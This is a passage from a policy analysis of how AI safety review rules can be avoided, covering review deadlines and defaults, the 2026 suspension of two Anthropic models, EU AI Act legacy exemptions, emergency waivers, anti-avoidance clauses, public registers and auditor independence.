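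A provider could still abuse the arrangement by presenting a commercial launch as a year-long "test" in 200 schools. The authority could object that a real test wouldn't need so many schools or so much time, but only if somebody there looked at the plan. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider would also need a conformity assessment to keep selling the grader after the test.

### Six models and two review teams

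A deadline that is long enough to review one model can be too short when several arrive together. In a hypothetical example, six developers file on the same day with an agency that can review two models at a time. Each review takes 40 days, and developers may deploy after 60 days if the agency hasn't finished.

The agency finishes reviewing two models on day 40 and starts on the next two. On day 60 it is halfway through those and has not started the last two. The developers of these four models may now deploy without a finished review, although the agency has worked without a break and each review takes only 40 of the 60 days allowed.

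| Change to the example | Models deployed without a finished review | Day the last model is deployed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 60 |
| Clock pauses for 20 days for the last four files, which are incomplete | 2 | 80 |
| Agency can review four models at a time | 2 | 60 |
| Agency can review six models at a time | 0 | 40 |
| No deployment until the review is finished | 0 | 120 |

Pausing the clock while a developer supplies missing documents removes the incentive to submit an incomplete file. In the example, it also gives the agency time to finish the third and fourth models on day 80, when their clocks expire. The pause helps partly by accident, because the reviewers were busy with other models during it. An agency that is behind can use the same power to extend its deadline by asking for one more document. A fair rule would allow one request for missing documents, early in the period, and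 would list in advance what a complete file contains.

Doubling the number of reviewers halves the number of unfinished reviews, and eliminating the backlog takes three times the original staff. Most of those people would have little to do in a quiet month, and recruiting them may be slow because the work requires security clearances. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviewers.

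The agency wouldn't need more staff if the six models arrived 20 days apart. A review team would then be free for each one, and every model would be ready 40 days after filing. An agency could encourage this by letting developers book review slots, as airlines book runway slots at busy airports. But developers often want to respond to a rival's launch within days, so they would tend to bunch their filings anyway.

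The agency could also screen each model for five days first, finishing all six screenings on day 15. It could then give the two most worrying models the full 40-day review, finishing on day 55. Four models would still be released without a full review, but reviewers would have chosen them because they looked safer, rather than skipping them only because of their place in the queue, as in the original example.

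Refusal by default prevents every unreviewed deployment but makes the last two developers wait 120 days. The average wait rises from about 53 days to 80. The first two models wait no longer than before. Together, the other four spend three-quarters of the extra time under review and the rest in the queue.

### Three business days for a gun

Gun sales in the United States have had a permissive default for decades. When someone buys a gun from a licensed dealer, the dealer has to request a background check, which the FBI runs in most states. The FBI settles about nine checks in ten while the dealer waits. For the rest, it looks for more records, for example to find out whether an old arrest led to a conviction. If three business days pass without an answer, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun.

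In 2019, about 261,000 of the FBI's background checks on gun buyers, roughly 3% of the total, were still unresolved after three business days. Not all of those sales went ahead, because some buyers never came back and some dealers, including Walmart, have a policy of waiting for an answer. In about 3,000 cases, the FBI later found that the buyer was ineligible and already had the gun, and asked the federal firearms agency to retrieve it. Such cases nearly doubled in 2020, when gun sales surged during the pandemic.

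Three thousand out of 261,000 is a little over 1%, but the true share of ineligible buyers is probably higher. The FBI deletes checks it hasn't finished after about 90 days, and it deleted more than a million between 2014 and mid-2019. Nobody knows how many of those buyers were ineligible or how many got their guns.

The rule that lets a sale proceed when time runs out also applies mostly to buyers with something in their past that needs explaining, because a buyer with a clean record gets an answer in minutes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that about 30% of refusals based on a domestic-violence conviction took longer than three business days. Over ten years, about 6,700 guns went to people with such convictions before the FBI finished checking. These cases take longer because local records often don't show whether an assault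 victim was a partner or a stranger.

In 2015 a young man with a recent drug arrest bought a pistol in South Carolina under this default, after an FBI examiner had failed to find the right police report in time. He used it to murder nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director said the check should have stopped the sale.

AI reviews might have a similar problem, since a review is likely to run late when the testers have found something they don't understand. The rest of the comparison is weaker. The FBI compares a name with existing records, while the reviewer of a new model is looking for abilities that may be new. The FBI handles millions of checks a year, but an AI agency might handle a few dozen, each of which would deserve a senior official's attention before the deadline. A late gun check affects one buyer, whereas millions of people might use a model within a week. But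 a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers much faster than federal agents can collect 3,000 guns.

More time would help only where more work could settle the question. An examiner running a gun background check may need just two more days after finding the right courthouse, but even two months won't help if the records don't exist. Congress made a similar distinction in 2022 for gun buyers under 21. If the first three days turn up a juvenile record that might disqualify the buyer, the FBI gets up to ten business days in all. An AI law could similarly require reviewers to name the unresolved danger and the test they still want to run before they get an extension.

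### How much a delay costs

Epoch AI, which ranks models on a combined index of their abilities, has found that the leading model now tends to lose first place within months. Suppose a new model would lead for 90 days without a waiting period. If a review delays its release by 60 days while a rival launches on schedule, the developer loses two-thirds of its time in the lead.

If the rival also has to wait 60 days, the first developer's 90-day lead starts later but is no shorter. Its customers go without the better model for two months, and the developer loses two months of income from it. Unequal waits are therefore the greater threat to developers. In the queue example under refusal by default, the last pair would deploy 80 days after the first pair, so a position near the front could be worth nearly the whole lead. Companies would file as early as possible to hold their place, perhaps before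 they had finished the model.

If a gate doesn't cover every developer, the whole burden of the delay falls on those that take part. A foreign company that releases open weights from its own country can ignore an American review, and the White House has left open-weight models out of its voluntary scheme anyway.

A waiting period may delay a release by less than its full length, because developers spend weeks on their own tests, documentation and marketing after training ends. A developer could submit the model at the start of those weeks, and the review would delay the release only if it took longer than that work. The government might then be testing a version that the developer later changed. Gottheimer's bill requires another review after a substantial modification, which limits how early a developer can usefully file.

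Some people consider the delay itself a benefit. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI systems do what people intend. He meant a slowdown of the whole industry, which a 30-day review of a finished model wouldn't cause, since the developer could keep training the next one during the review.

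A company weeks from a large stock-market flotation may be less willing to wait, because even a short delay may be very expensive. This raises d, the cost of each day's delay in the earlier inequality. In the Senate debate on the Safety Board bill, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest flotations in history would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares instead.

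### Whether silence should mean refusal

With a permissive default, the public bears the risk when an agency is slow. The agency may be slow because Congress gave it too little money, and developers that would rather skip the review have no reason to ask Congress for more. Refusal by default gives developers a reason to want the agency well funded. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has committed to target times for its reviews. The companies agreed to this because they couldn't sell a new drug until the FDA finished reviewing it.

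Refusal also suits decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. If a developer publishes them on day 61, a review that finds a danger on day 70 comes too late.

Opponents answer that an agency could then stop a product by doing nothing. A company can challenge the reasons in a written refusal in court, but it has no reasons to challenge if the agency never replies. American courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but the case might well outlast the model's lead over its competitors. The danger is greater if officials dislike the company. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Under refusal by default, an administration in such a dispute could block the company's model by not reviewing its application.

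Reviewers also have personal reasons to be slow. If they approve a dangerous model, people will know who approved it, but few will blame them for a useful model that arrived three months late. Those who would have benefited may not know what they missed. If the model finds flaws in software, they include hospitals and banks that attackers break into during the wait.

Refusal by default doesn't remove the pressure of a deadline either. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last weeks before a target date were more likely to run into safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the study's data. The likely explanation is that reviewers about to miss a target approved drugs they might otherwise have examined for longer, even though the law let them keep the drugs off the market.

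AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a now-defunct Senate bill that would have taken a stricter approach by setting up an AI review office and prohibiting the deployment of risky models.

The case for refusal is therefore strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a partial default seems better. At the deadline, the developer could supply a limited number of identified customers, and the agency would have to explain in writing what it still needed to check. In the queue example, four models would go into limited release on day 60, and the agency would clear two of them for everyone on day 80 and the other two on day 120. The developers would earn some money in the meantime, and dangerous models would reach fewer people. However, the chosen customers would get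 an advantage over their competitors, and a determined attacker might be one of them or steal an account.

### Fable 5 and the power to stop a model later

A permissive default is less risky if the government can withdraw a model after release. The clearest example so far is the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five Democratic senators described the sequence of events in a letter reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

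On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order that disclaimed any licensing scheme, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It acted under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The department cited a national security concern but didn't say what it was. The senators say the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours.

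The company and the department negotiated in private. On 26 June a group of trusted partners got Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls. Access resumed on 1 July, according to The News International. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the legal technology company Legion LegalTech had sued over the controls and that members of both parties had questioned the legal basis for them. The department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

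The suspension was much harsher than anything the voluntary scheme allows, and the law behind it set no time limit for review. Anthropic didn't know how long the suspension would last or what standard it had to meet. The interruption was shorter than a 30-day review, but it probably did more harm per day because customers lost a product they had already built into their work, while a delay before release only keeps people from something they don't have yet.

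Testers might have found the jailbreak in a 30-day review before release, but some jailbreaks appear only after thousands of users have tried to find one. A government that relies entirely on reviews before release will miss those, so it needs some power to act afterward, whatever happens by default when the waiting period expires.

The suspension may also have made companies feel less free to refuse requests under the voluntary scheme. The senators write that OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials about the risk, but it also had good reason to accept a request after seeing a competitor lose its best products within hours. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to the decision. The senators asked the administration which legal powers it relies on when it tells a company to change a model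 and mentions export controls as the alternative.

They also asked for published criteria, notice, time limits for decisions and a right of appeal. They argued, in part, that unpredictable suspensions drive customers to Chinese models, citing as evidence that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after 12 June. Share prices rise for many reasons, and the letter doesn't show that customers switched, although a business that lost its main AI system overnight would sensibly look for a second supplier.

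The FRONTIER Act would explicitly let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only through orders that expire. According to a summary of the July version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and at a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify it. If the department did nothing before an order expired, the developer could put the model back on the market.

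An 18-day suspension would be well within those limits, but the reason for it might not qualify. A narrow jailbreak probably isn't an imminent catastrophe unless it helps someone make something like a biological weapon. If it didn't qualify, the Commerce Department would have to take no action or go back to export controls, if the final law still let it use them for this purpose.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge decide whether to suspend a model. CNA reports that independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to alert the Commerce Department. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after what happened in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Leaving the decision to a judge would protect developers from being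 suspended without reasons. But the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled, so the draft would also need a deadline for the court or a temporary order that took effect immediately.

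## Legacy systems, transition dates and emergency waivers

An operator can avoid a gate by deploying before it takes effect. Legislatures usually set a future start date so that operators can prepare, and they often exempt legacy systems, meaning those already deployed by that date. Many rules also let an official waive the gate in an emergency.

### Article 111 and the new dates

Less than a week before the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Companies that had bet on a delay avoided spending money that those preparing on time had already spent, which gives both a reason to wait before the next deadline.

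The delay also enlarged the exemption for legacy systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves it to the new start dates, which are 16 months later for Annex III uses and two years later for Annex I products, so new systems released in those periods are also exempt.

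The preamble to the amending law broadens the exemption further by applying it to a "type and model" of system, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date may go on selling others of the same design. Under EU product law, the rules for each unit normally depend on when that unit reaches the market. Under the new reading, a company could sell one copy on 1 December 2027 and 10,000 from the next day, all without an assessment.

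Other systems and models have their own transition dates. Article 111(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets the date for AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and border checks.

| System or model | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk use on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
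| High-risk product under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Component of the EU's large databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic content (duty to mark output) | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 December 2026 |

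Only the first two rows have no end date. A state school's exam-grading software will probably have to comply by August 2030, because its buyer is a public authority, but a private school could use the same software indefinitely without complying. The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

### One exam grader and its updates

Suppose the company with the exam grader sells its first copy to a private school on 2 November 2027, a month before the rules start, and keeps working on the software.

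| Date | Event | Does the Act's high-risk regime now apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2027 | First school buys version 1 | No |
| 10 December 2027 | Company issues a security patch | No |
| February 2028 | 300 more private schools buy the software | No, on the preamble's reading |
| June 2028 | Company retrains the grader on new essays, and 3% of grades change | Arguable |
| January 2029 | Company replaces the underlying language model | Probably |
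| September 2029 | Software starts to watch pupils for cheating during exams | Yes |

The Act doesn't define a significant change in design. Recital 177 treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption in similar terms. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a legacy system like the grader, which never had an initial assessment. There is no list of planned changes, and nobody has established whether the grader met the requirements before the change.

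The cheating detector clearly brings the grader into scope, because it gives the software a new purpose that is itself on the high-risk list. The new language model probably brings it into scope eight months earlier, since tests of the old model would reveal little about the new one's errors. The company could reply that the grader still does the same job with the same essays. If the authority won that argument, the grader would have been on sale without an assessment for 13 months after the rules started.

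The company could also make many small changes instead of one large one. Suppose it retrains the grader every three months, and each update changes 3% of grades. After three years, as many as 36% of pupils could get a different grade from the one version 1 would have given them, although no single update looked significant. Article 111 doesn't specify whether an authority should compare each version with the one before it or with the version on sale at the cut-off. It refers to "significant changes" in the plural, which gives an authority some support for adding the updates together.

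More troubling, the company might stop improving the software. If it found that the grader marked dyslexic pupils too harshly, fixing the flaw might require retraining, which might end the exemption, so it would be cheaper to leave the flaw alone.

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

American air pollution law has been looser for old plants than for new ones since the 1970s, so researchers have decades of data on what the owners of old plants did. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards for new plants. Amendments in 1977 required a permit review for new plants and for existing plants that underwent a major modification. Owners who made no such modification could keep running their old plants under the looser rules.

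Many did so for a long time. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. Per unit of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units. These figures don't measure how much the exemption contributed, because owners build power stations to last for decades under any rules.

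Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue tried to isolate the effect of regulation in a 1993 study of 44 electric utilities, covering 1969 to 1983. They modelled equipment age and emissions together, using differences in regulation between utilities and over time. They estimated that regulation had raised the average age of the equipment by about three years, but found no statistically significant effect of that ageing on total emissions.

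In a 2004 study, John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone used records from 1980 to 1990 to compare changes to existing plants in parts of New York State with stricter and looser air rules. They found that the permit review made owners less likely to modify their plants and did little to hasten the closure of dirty ones. This is the closest parallel to the exam grader, since both rules withdraw an exemption when the owner makes a large enough change. The study covers only one state and one decade, and the places compared may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

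Owners also had a reason to describe a big refit as routine maintenance, which didn't count as a modification. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to settle disputes over this with a rule that replacing parts worth up to 20% of a unit's value could count as routine. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the statute covered "any physical change" that increased emissions. A software company that calls a new model a "maintenance release" would be making a similar argument.

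### The limited evidence from AI

No comparable study exists for AI, because the EU's high-risk rules haven't started. The effect may well be weaker. A boiler can run for 50 years, but companies that rent out language models regularly retire old versions, and a grader built on a retired version would have to change. Software on a customer's own computers can last much longer, and some banks still use programs from the 1970s.

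In March 2024 the White House gave federal agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* lists 227 such uses, of which 206 (91%) received extensions of up to a year. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the policy and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026, 16 months after the original one.

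Officials reviewed each agency's reasons, its plans for reducing risk in the meantime and the services that would stop if the system were switched off, so the extensions don't prove that agencies were stalling. But an official deciding whether to shut down a working system will usually find a reason to keep it, and that reason may be just as strong a year later.

### Urgency under Articles 46 and 5

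Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its provider has finished the conformity assessment. The provider must submit a justified request. The authority may agree only for exceptional reasons, such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of important infrastructure, and only for a limited period while the assessment continues. It must also conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements for high-risk AI, which an authority in a hurry may find hard to check without a completed assessment.

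The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the authorisation as justified, much as Article 60 treats silence as approval for real-world tests.

In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection services may start using a specific system without authorisation, provided they request it during or after use without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results. These waivers are not needed yet, because the assessment they postpone is not required until December 2027.

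The urgency rule for live facial recognition is already in force. Article 5 bans police from using it in public places except for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. Even for those purposes, police may use it only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In a justified emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

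This waiver is well designed because it names the person who decides afterwards, sets a deadline in hours and attaches a consequence to refusal. But deletion cannot make an officer forget a name already seen on the screen or undo an arrest.

### Waivers for American federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Having a human oversee the decision doesn't by itself take a system out of this category. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system.

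Each agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system:

- The officer consults other relevant officials and assesses the risks of that system in its setting.
- The officer finds in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- Within 30 days, the officer reports the waiver to OMB with the reasons and evidence.
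- The agency publishes a summary, as far as the law allows.
- The officer certifies each year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time.

The officer may not delegate the decision, but the same officer grants and renews the waiver and can renew it any number of times. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency that withholds a use from the public must still publish how many of its uses have a waiver and how many safeguards it has waived for each.

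An agency may run a pilot programme without a waiver or the full set of safeguards if the programme is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must still let people opt in or out where possible, and apply the safeguards where practicable. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so an agency could claim the exemption for a one-month trial with 50 volunteers or a two-year trial at 20 airports.

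### How many waivers agencies have disclosed

Agencies have disclosed hardly any waivers. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 deadline for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most agencies didn't mention waivers in their inventories. The reporters called the Energy Department "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use and described a single example, a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had waived the independent review, even though it also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary.

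Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across 56 agencies. Most are not high-impact, but the Department of Veterans Affairs alone had 90 deployed high-impact uses.

Agencies have easier ways to avoid the safeguards, so the low count doesn't show that they apply them. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to "pre-deployment". Some of these decisions were probably correct, since a general office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, hadn't posted updated inventories.

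The health department labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* Veterans Affairs gave 59% of its uses that label. The health department no longer applies it to a system that analyses data about the parents and guardians of separated migrant children. The department didn't answer questions about its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it misclassified anything. An agency that classifies so few uses as high-impact will seldom need to ask for a waiver.

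### Homeland Security's wider power

Agencies can write their own waiver rules. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", as The National Law Review notes. By contrast, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a Department of Homeland Security directive, in effect since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. One of those prohibitions covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour.

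Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the officer can grant a waiver without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting duty should still apply if the officer waives one of OMB's safeguards. It may not apply if the officer waives a prohibition that exists only in the department's own directive. Such a waiver would remove more protection than one under M-25-21, and the public might never hear of it. Nothing in Wilkinson's account suggests that the officer has used this power.

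### Senior review of autonomous weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires certain autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The 2023 text sets no end date for such a waiver.

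The number of waivers is not public. Congress has required the department to notify the defence committees of waivers, which allows some oversight without publishing details an enemy could use.

Requests for waivers may become more common as the Pentagon buys more autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that the administration sought $55 billion for the group developing them, up from $225 million. If the number of new weapons grows nearly that fast and the number of senior reviewers doesn't, officials could start treating the backlog as an urgent need that justifies a waiver. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". A presidential memorandum in June gave the department 90 days to update it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon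 sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, so the waiver clause may change too.

### Why operators need time and exceptions

Some systems can't pass a new gate when it takes effect, even if their owners want to comply. A company that trained a model in 2022 may not have kept the records that a conformity assessment requires, and can't recreate them. If every provider had to finish on the same day, they would compete for the same few assessors and lawyers. Schools and hospitals that relied on the old systems would lose them mid-year, and the replacements might be worse.

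The EU also had a particular reason to wait, because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its summary of the adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), links the new dates to the need for standards and support. Late standards justify a later start, but they are a weaker reason to exempt legacy systems permanently, since the makers of those systems will have the same access to the standards in 2030 as anyone else.

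Urgency powers are justified by the harm that waiting can cause. If a child has been missing for three hours, a judge's approval the next morning may come too late. After an earthquake, a rescue service might reasonably use a half-tested system to find survivors, because without it the service would search fewer buildings.

Officials in a hurry also make mistakes. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests without its review. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply for emergency authorisation. Two of the officials responsible, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that they would not have allowed unreviewed tests onto the market if they had known then what they learned later. A quick review would have kept many of the inaccurate tests off the market while only slightly delaying the good ones.

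### End dates, cumulative tests and expiring waivers

The EU could give every legacy system an end date by applying the August 2030 deadline for public authorities to private users as well. Providers of Annex III systems would still have two years and eight months to comply after the rules started. Some small companies would withdraw old products rather than assess them, and their customers would have to buy replacements. A legislature can also change an end date, as the EU has just done.

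To catch gradual change, an authority could compare each new version with the one on sale at the cut-off date. The provider of the exam grader could run both versions on the same 1,000 essays, and would need an assessment if more than, say, 5% of the grades differed. If each retraining changed 3% of the grades, the second update could exceed that limit. The provider would have to keep a working copy of the old version and deposit a digital fingerprint of it with the authority, because otherwise nobody could prove in 2030 what it had been selling in 2027. This would cost little for software that runs on the provider's own machines, but it may be impossible for a product built on a rented model that its supplier later retires.

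A strict cumulative test would make the dyslexia problem worse, because every repair would use up part of the 5%. The law could exclude repairs if the provider documented the fault and showed that the update mainly affected the pupils concerned. Some providers would present ordinary improvements as repairs, but they would have to do so in writing and provide test results.

Waivers could expire after 90 days unless an official other than the one who granted them found that the emergency continued. This review would replace the yearly certificate from the same officer under M-25-21. It would add work during a real crisis, when experienced staff are scarce, so a legislature might allow one automatic renewal. An agency making a third request should be able to explain why it still hasn't tested the system.

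Reviewing emergency uses afterwards works better if somebody counts how often judges refuse approval. Suppose, for illustration, that judges refused 5% of ordinary requests for live facial recognition but 30% of requests that police made after they had already started using it. The police would then be claiming urgency too readily, and a national authority could tighten the conditions for emergency use. Publishing the two rates would reveal nothing about any particular investigation.

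Reviewing weapons afterwards offers much less protection, because nobody can undo a strike. The deputy secretary could instead limit a waiver to a stated number of weapons in one theatre while the senior review goes ahead. Commanders would get some of the weapons early, and the department could still stop the rest if the reviewers found a fault.

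## Design features that work across several gaps

Most of the repairs described so far close one kind of gap. Counting affiliates' revenue does nothing about a missed deadline, and an end date for legacy systems doesn't help with a public preview. An operator that finds one route closed may try another. Some features work whichever route the operator chooses, because they depend on why the operator made an arrangement or give someone outside the company a reason and a chance to notice it.

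### Clauses that look to the purpose

A general anti-avoidance clause lets an authority disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a rule. Such clauses have the longest history in tax law. Canada has had one since 1988. Its courts ask whether an arrangement brought a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer entered into it largely for that benefit, and whether the result frustrates the purpose of the provisions used.

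In *Deans Knight* (2023), Canada's Supreme Court considered a company with about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. The company would have lost most of the value of these deductions if someone had taken control of it. An investor therefore negotiated a contract that gave it much of a controlling owner's power without a majority of the votes. Seven of the eight judges refused the deductions because the investor had obtained the equivalent of control. A large AI developer could similarly have a nominally independent start-up with no sales release its model, and a court applying the same kind of anti-avoidance clause could ask who really ran the project.

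The clause doesn't always work. In 2021 the same court, by six votes to three, let a Luxembourg company keep a treaty exemption on a gain of more than C$380 million because the majority did not think the arrangement abused the treaty. An authority needs a clear statutory purpose, but the AI Act has two aims, promoting AI and protecting people, so each side could cite one. Court cases also can't show how many schemes such a clause deters. The *Deans Knight* judgment came about 15 years after the deal. A tax authority can still collect money with interest after that long, but a safety review of a 15-year-old model would be worthless.

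The main objection to a purpose clause is that people should be able to tell in advance what the law requires. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips exchange data. Nvidia then designed a chip that exchanged data more slowly, the A800, for Chinese customers, and a year later the government changed the rule to cover it. Nvidia could fairly say that it had complied with the first rule. Under a purpose clause, it would have had to guess whether officials wanted to limit the speed of chips sold to China or stop the sales entirely.

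Britain's 2013 tax clause reduces the uncertainty by covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. The tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. A safety gate could also have a milder remedy, where the authority orders the operator to complete the review and fines it only if it carries on without one. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a narrower clause that forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the law's numerical thresholds.

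### Public registers

A register of exemptions and waivers helps with several gaps because it can list research exemptions, legacy status and emergency permissions together. American aviation law has something close to this. A company that wants an exemption from a Federal Aviation Administration safety rule must explain why the exemption would not reduce safety, or how it would provide an equal level of safety. The agency normally publishes a summary of the request and invites comments.

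Britain has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to disclose them to the tax authority since 2004. The National Audit Office found in 2012 that the disclosures had helped the government change the law to close loopholes, but saw no evidence that people were using fewer schemes. Promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years.

Other operators can also learn from a register how to avoid the gate. The IRS, the American tax authority, publishes a list of abusive transactions but leaves out the details. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that, because of this, an expert needed at least nine hours to develop each usable strategy from such public sources. An AI register could likewise omit technical detail and give only the operator's name, the ground for the exemption, a short reason and an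 end date. It would still miss operators that never file anything, which is how most employers escaped notice under New York City's hiring law.

### Auditors and who pays them

An independent auditor can check an operator's claims about scope as well as its safety tests. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. A federal discussion draft, which has not been enacted, is more detailed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license "independent verification organizations" and could revoke a license for a material failure of independence. Each large developer would hire one of these organizations to verify that the developer follows its safety framework and that the framework is adequate. The organizations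 would report to CAISI.

The developer would thus choose and presumably pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there usually hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

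The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than the danger of a language model. But a legislature could copy most of the design cheaply by charging developers a fee and letting CAISI assign an auditor from the licensed organisations. Developers could then no longer pick the auditor that best understands their technology, which matters while few organisations can do the work.

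Auditors can depend on developers for computing and model access as well as fees. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that METR receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with, and that organisations without such a relationship often can't get full access to models. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism. Hatheway proposes university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and stable funding. These would be expensive and would compete for staff with an industry that hires nearly 70% of new AI PhDs.

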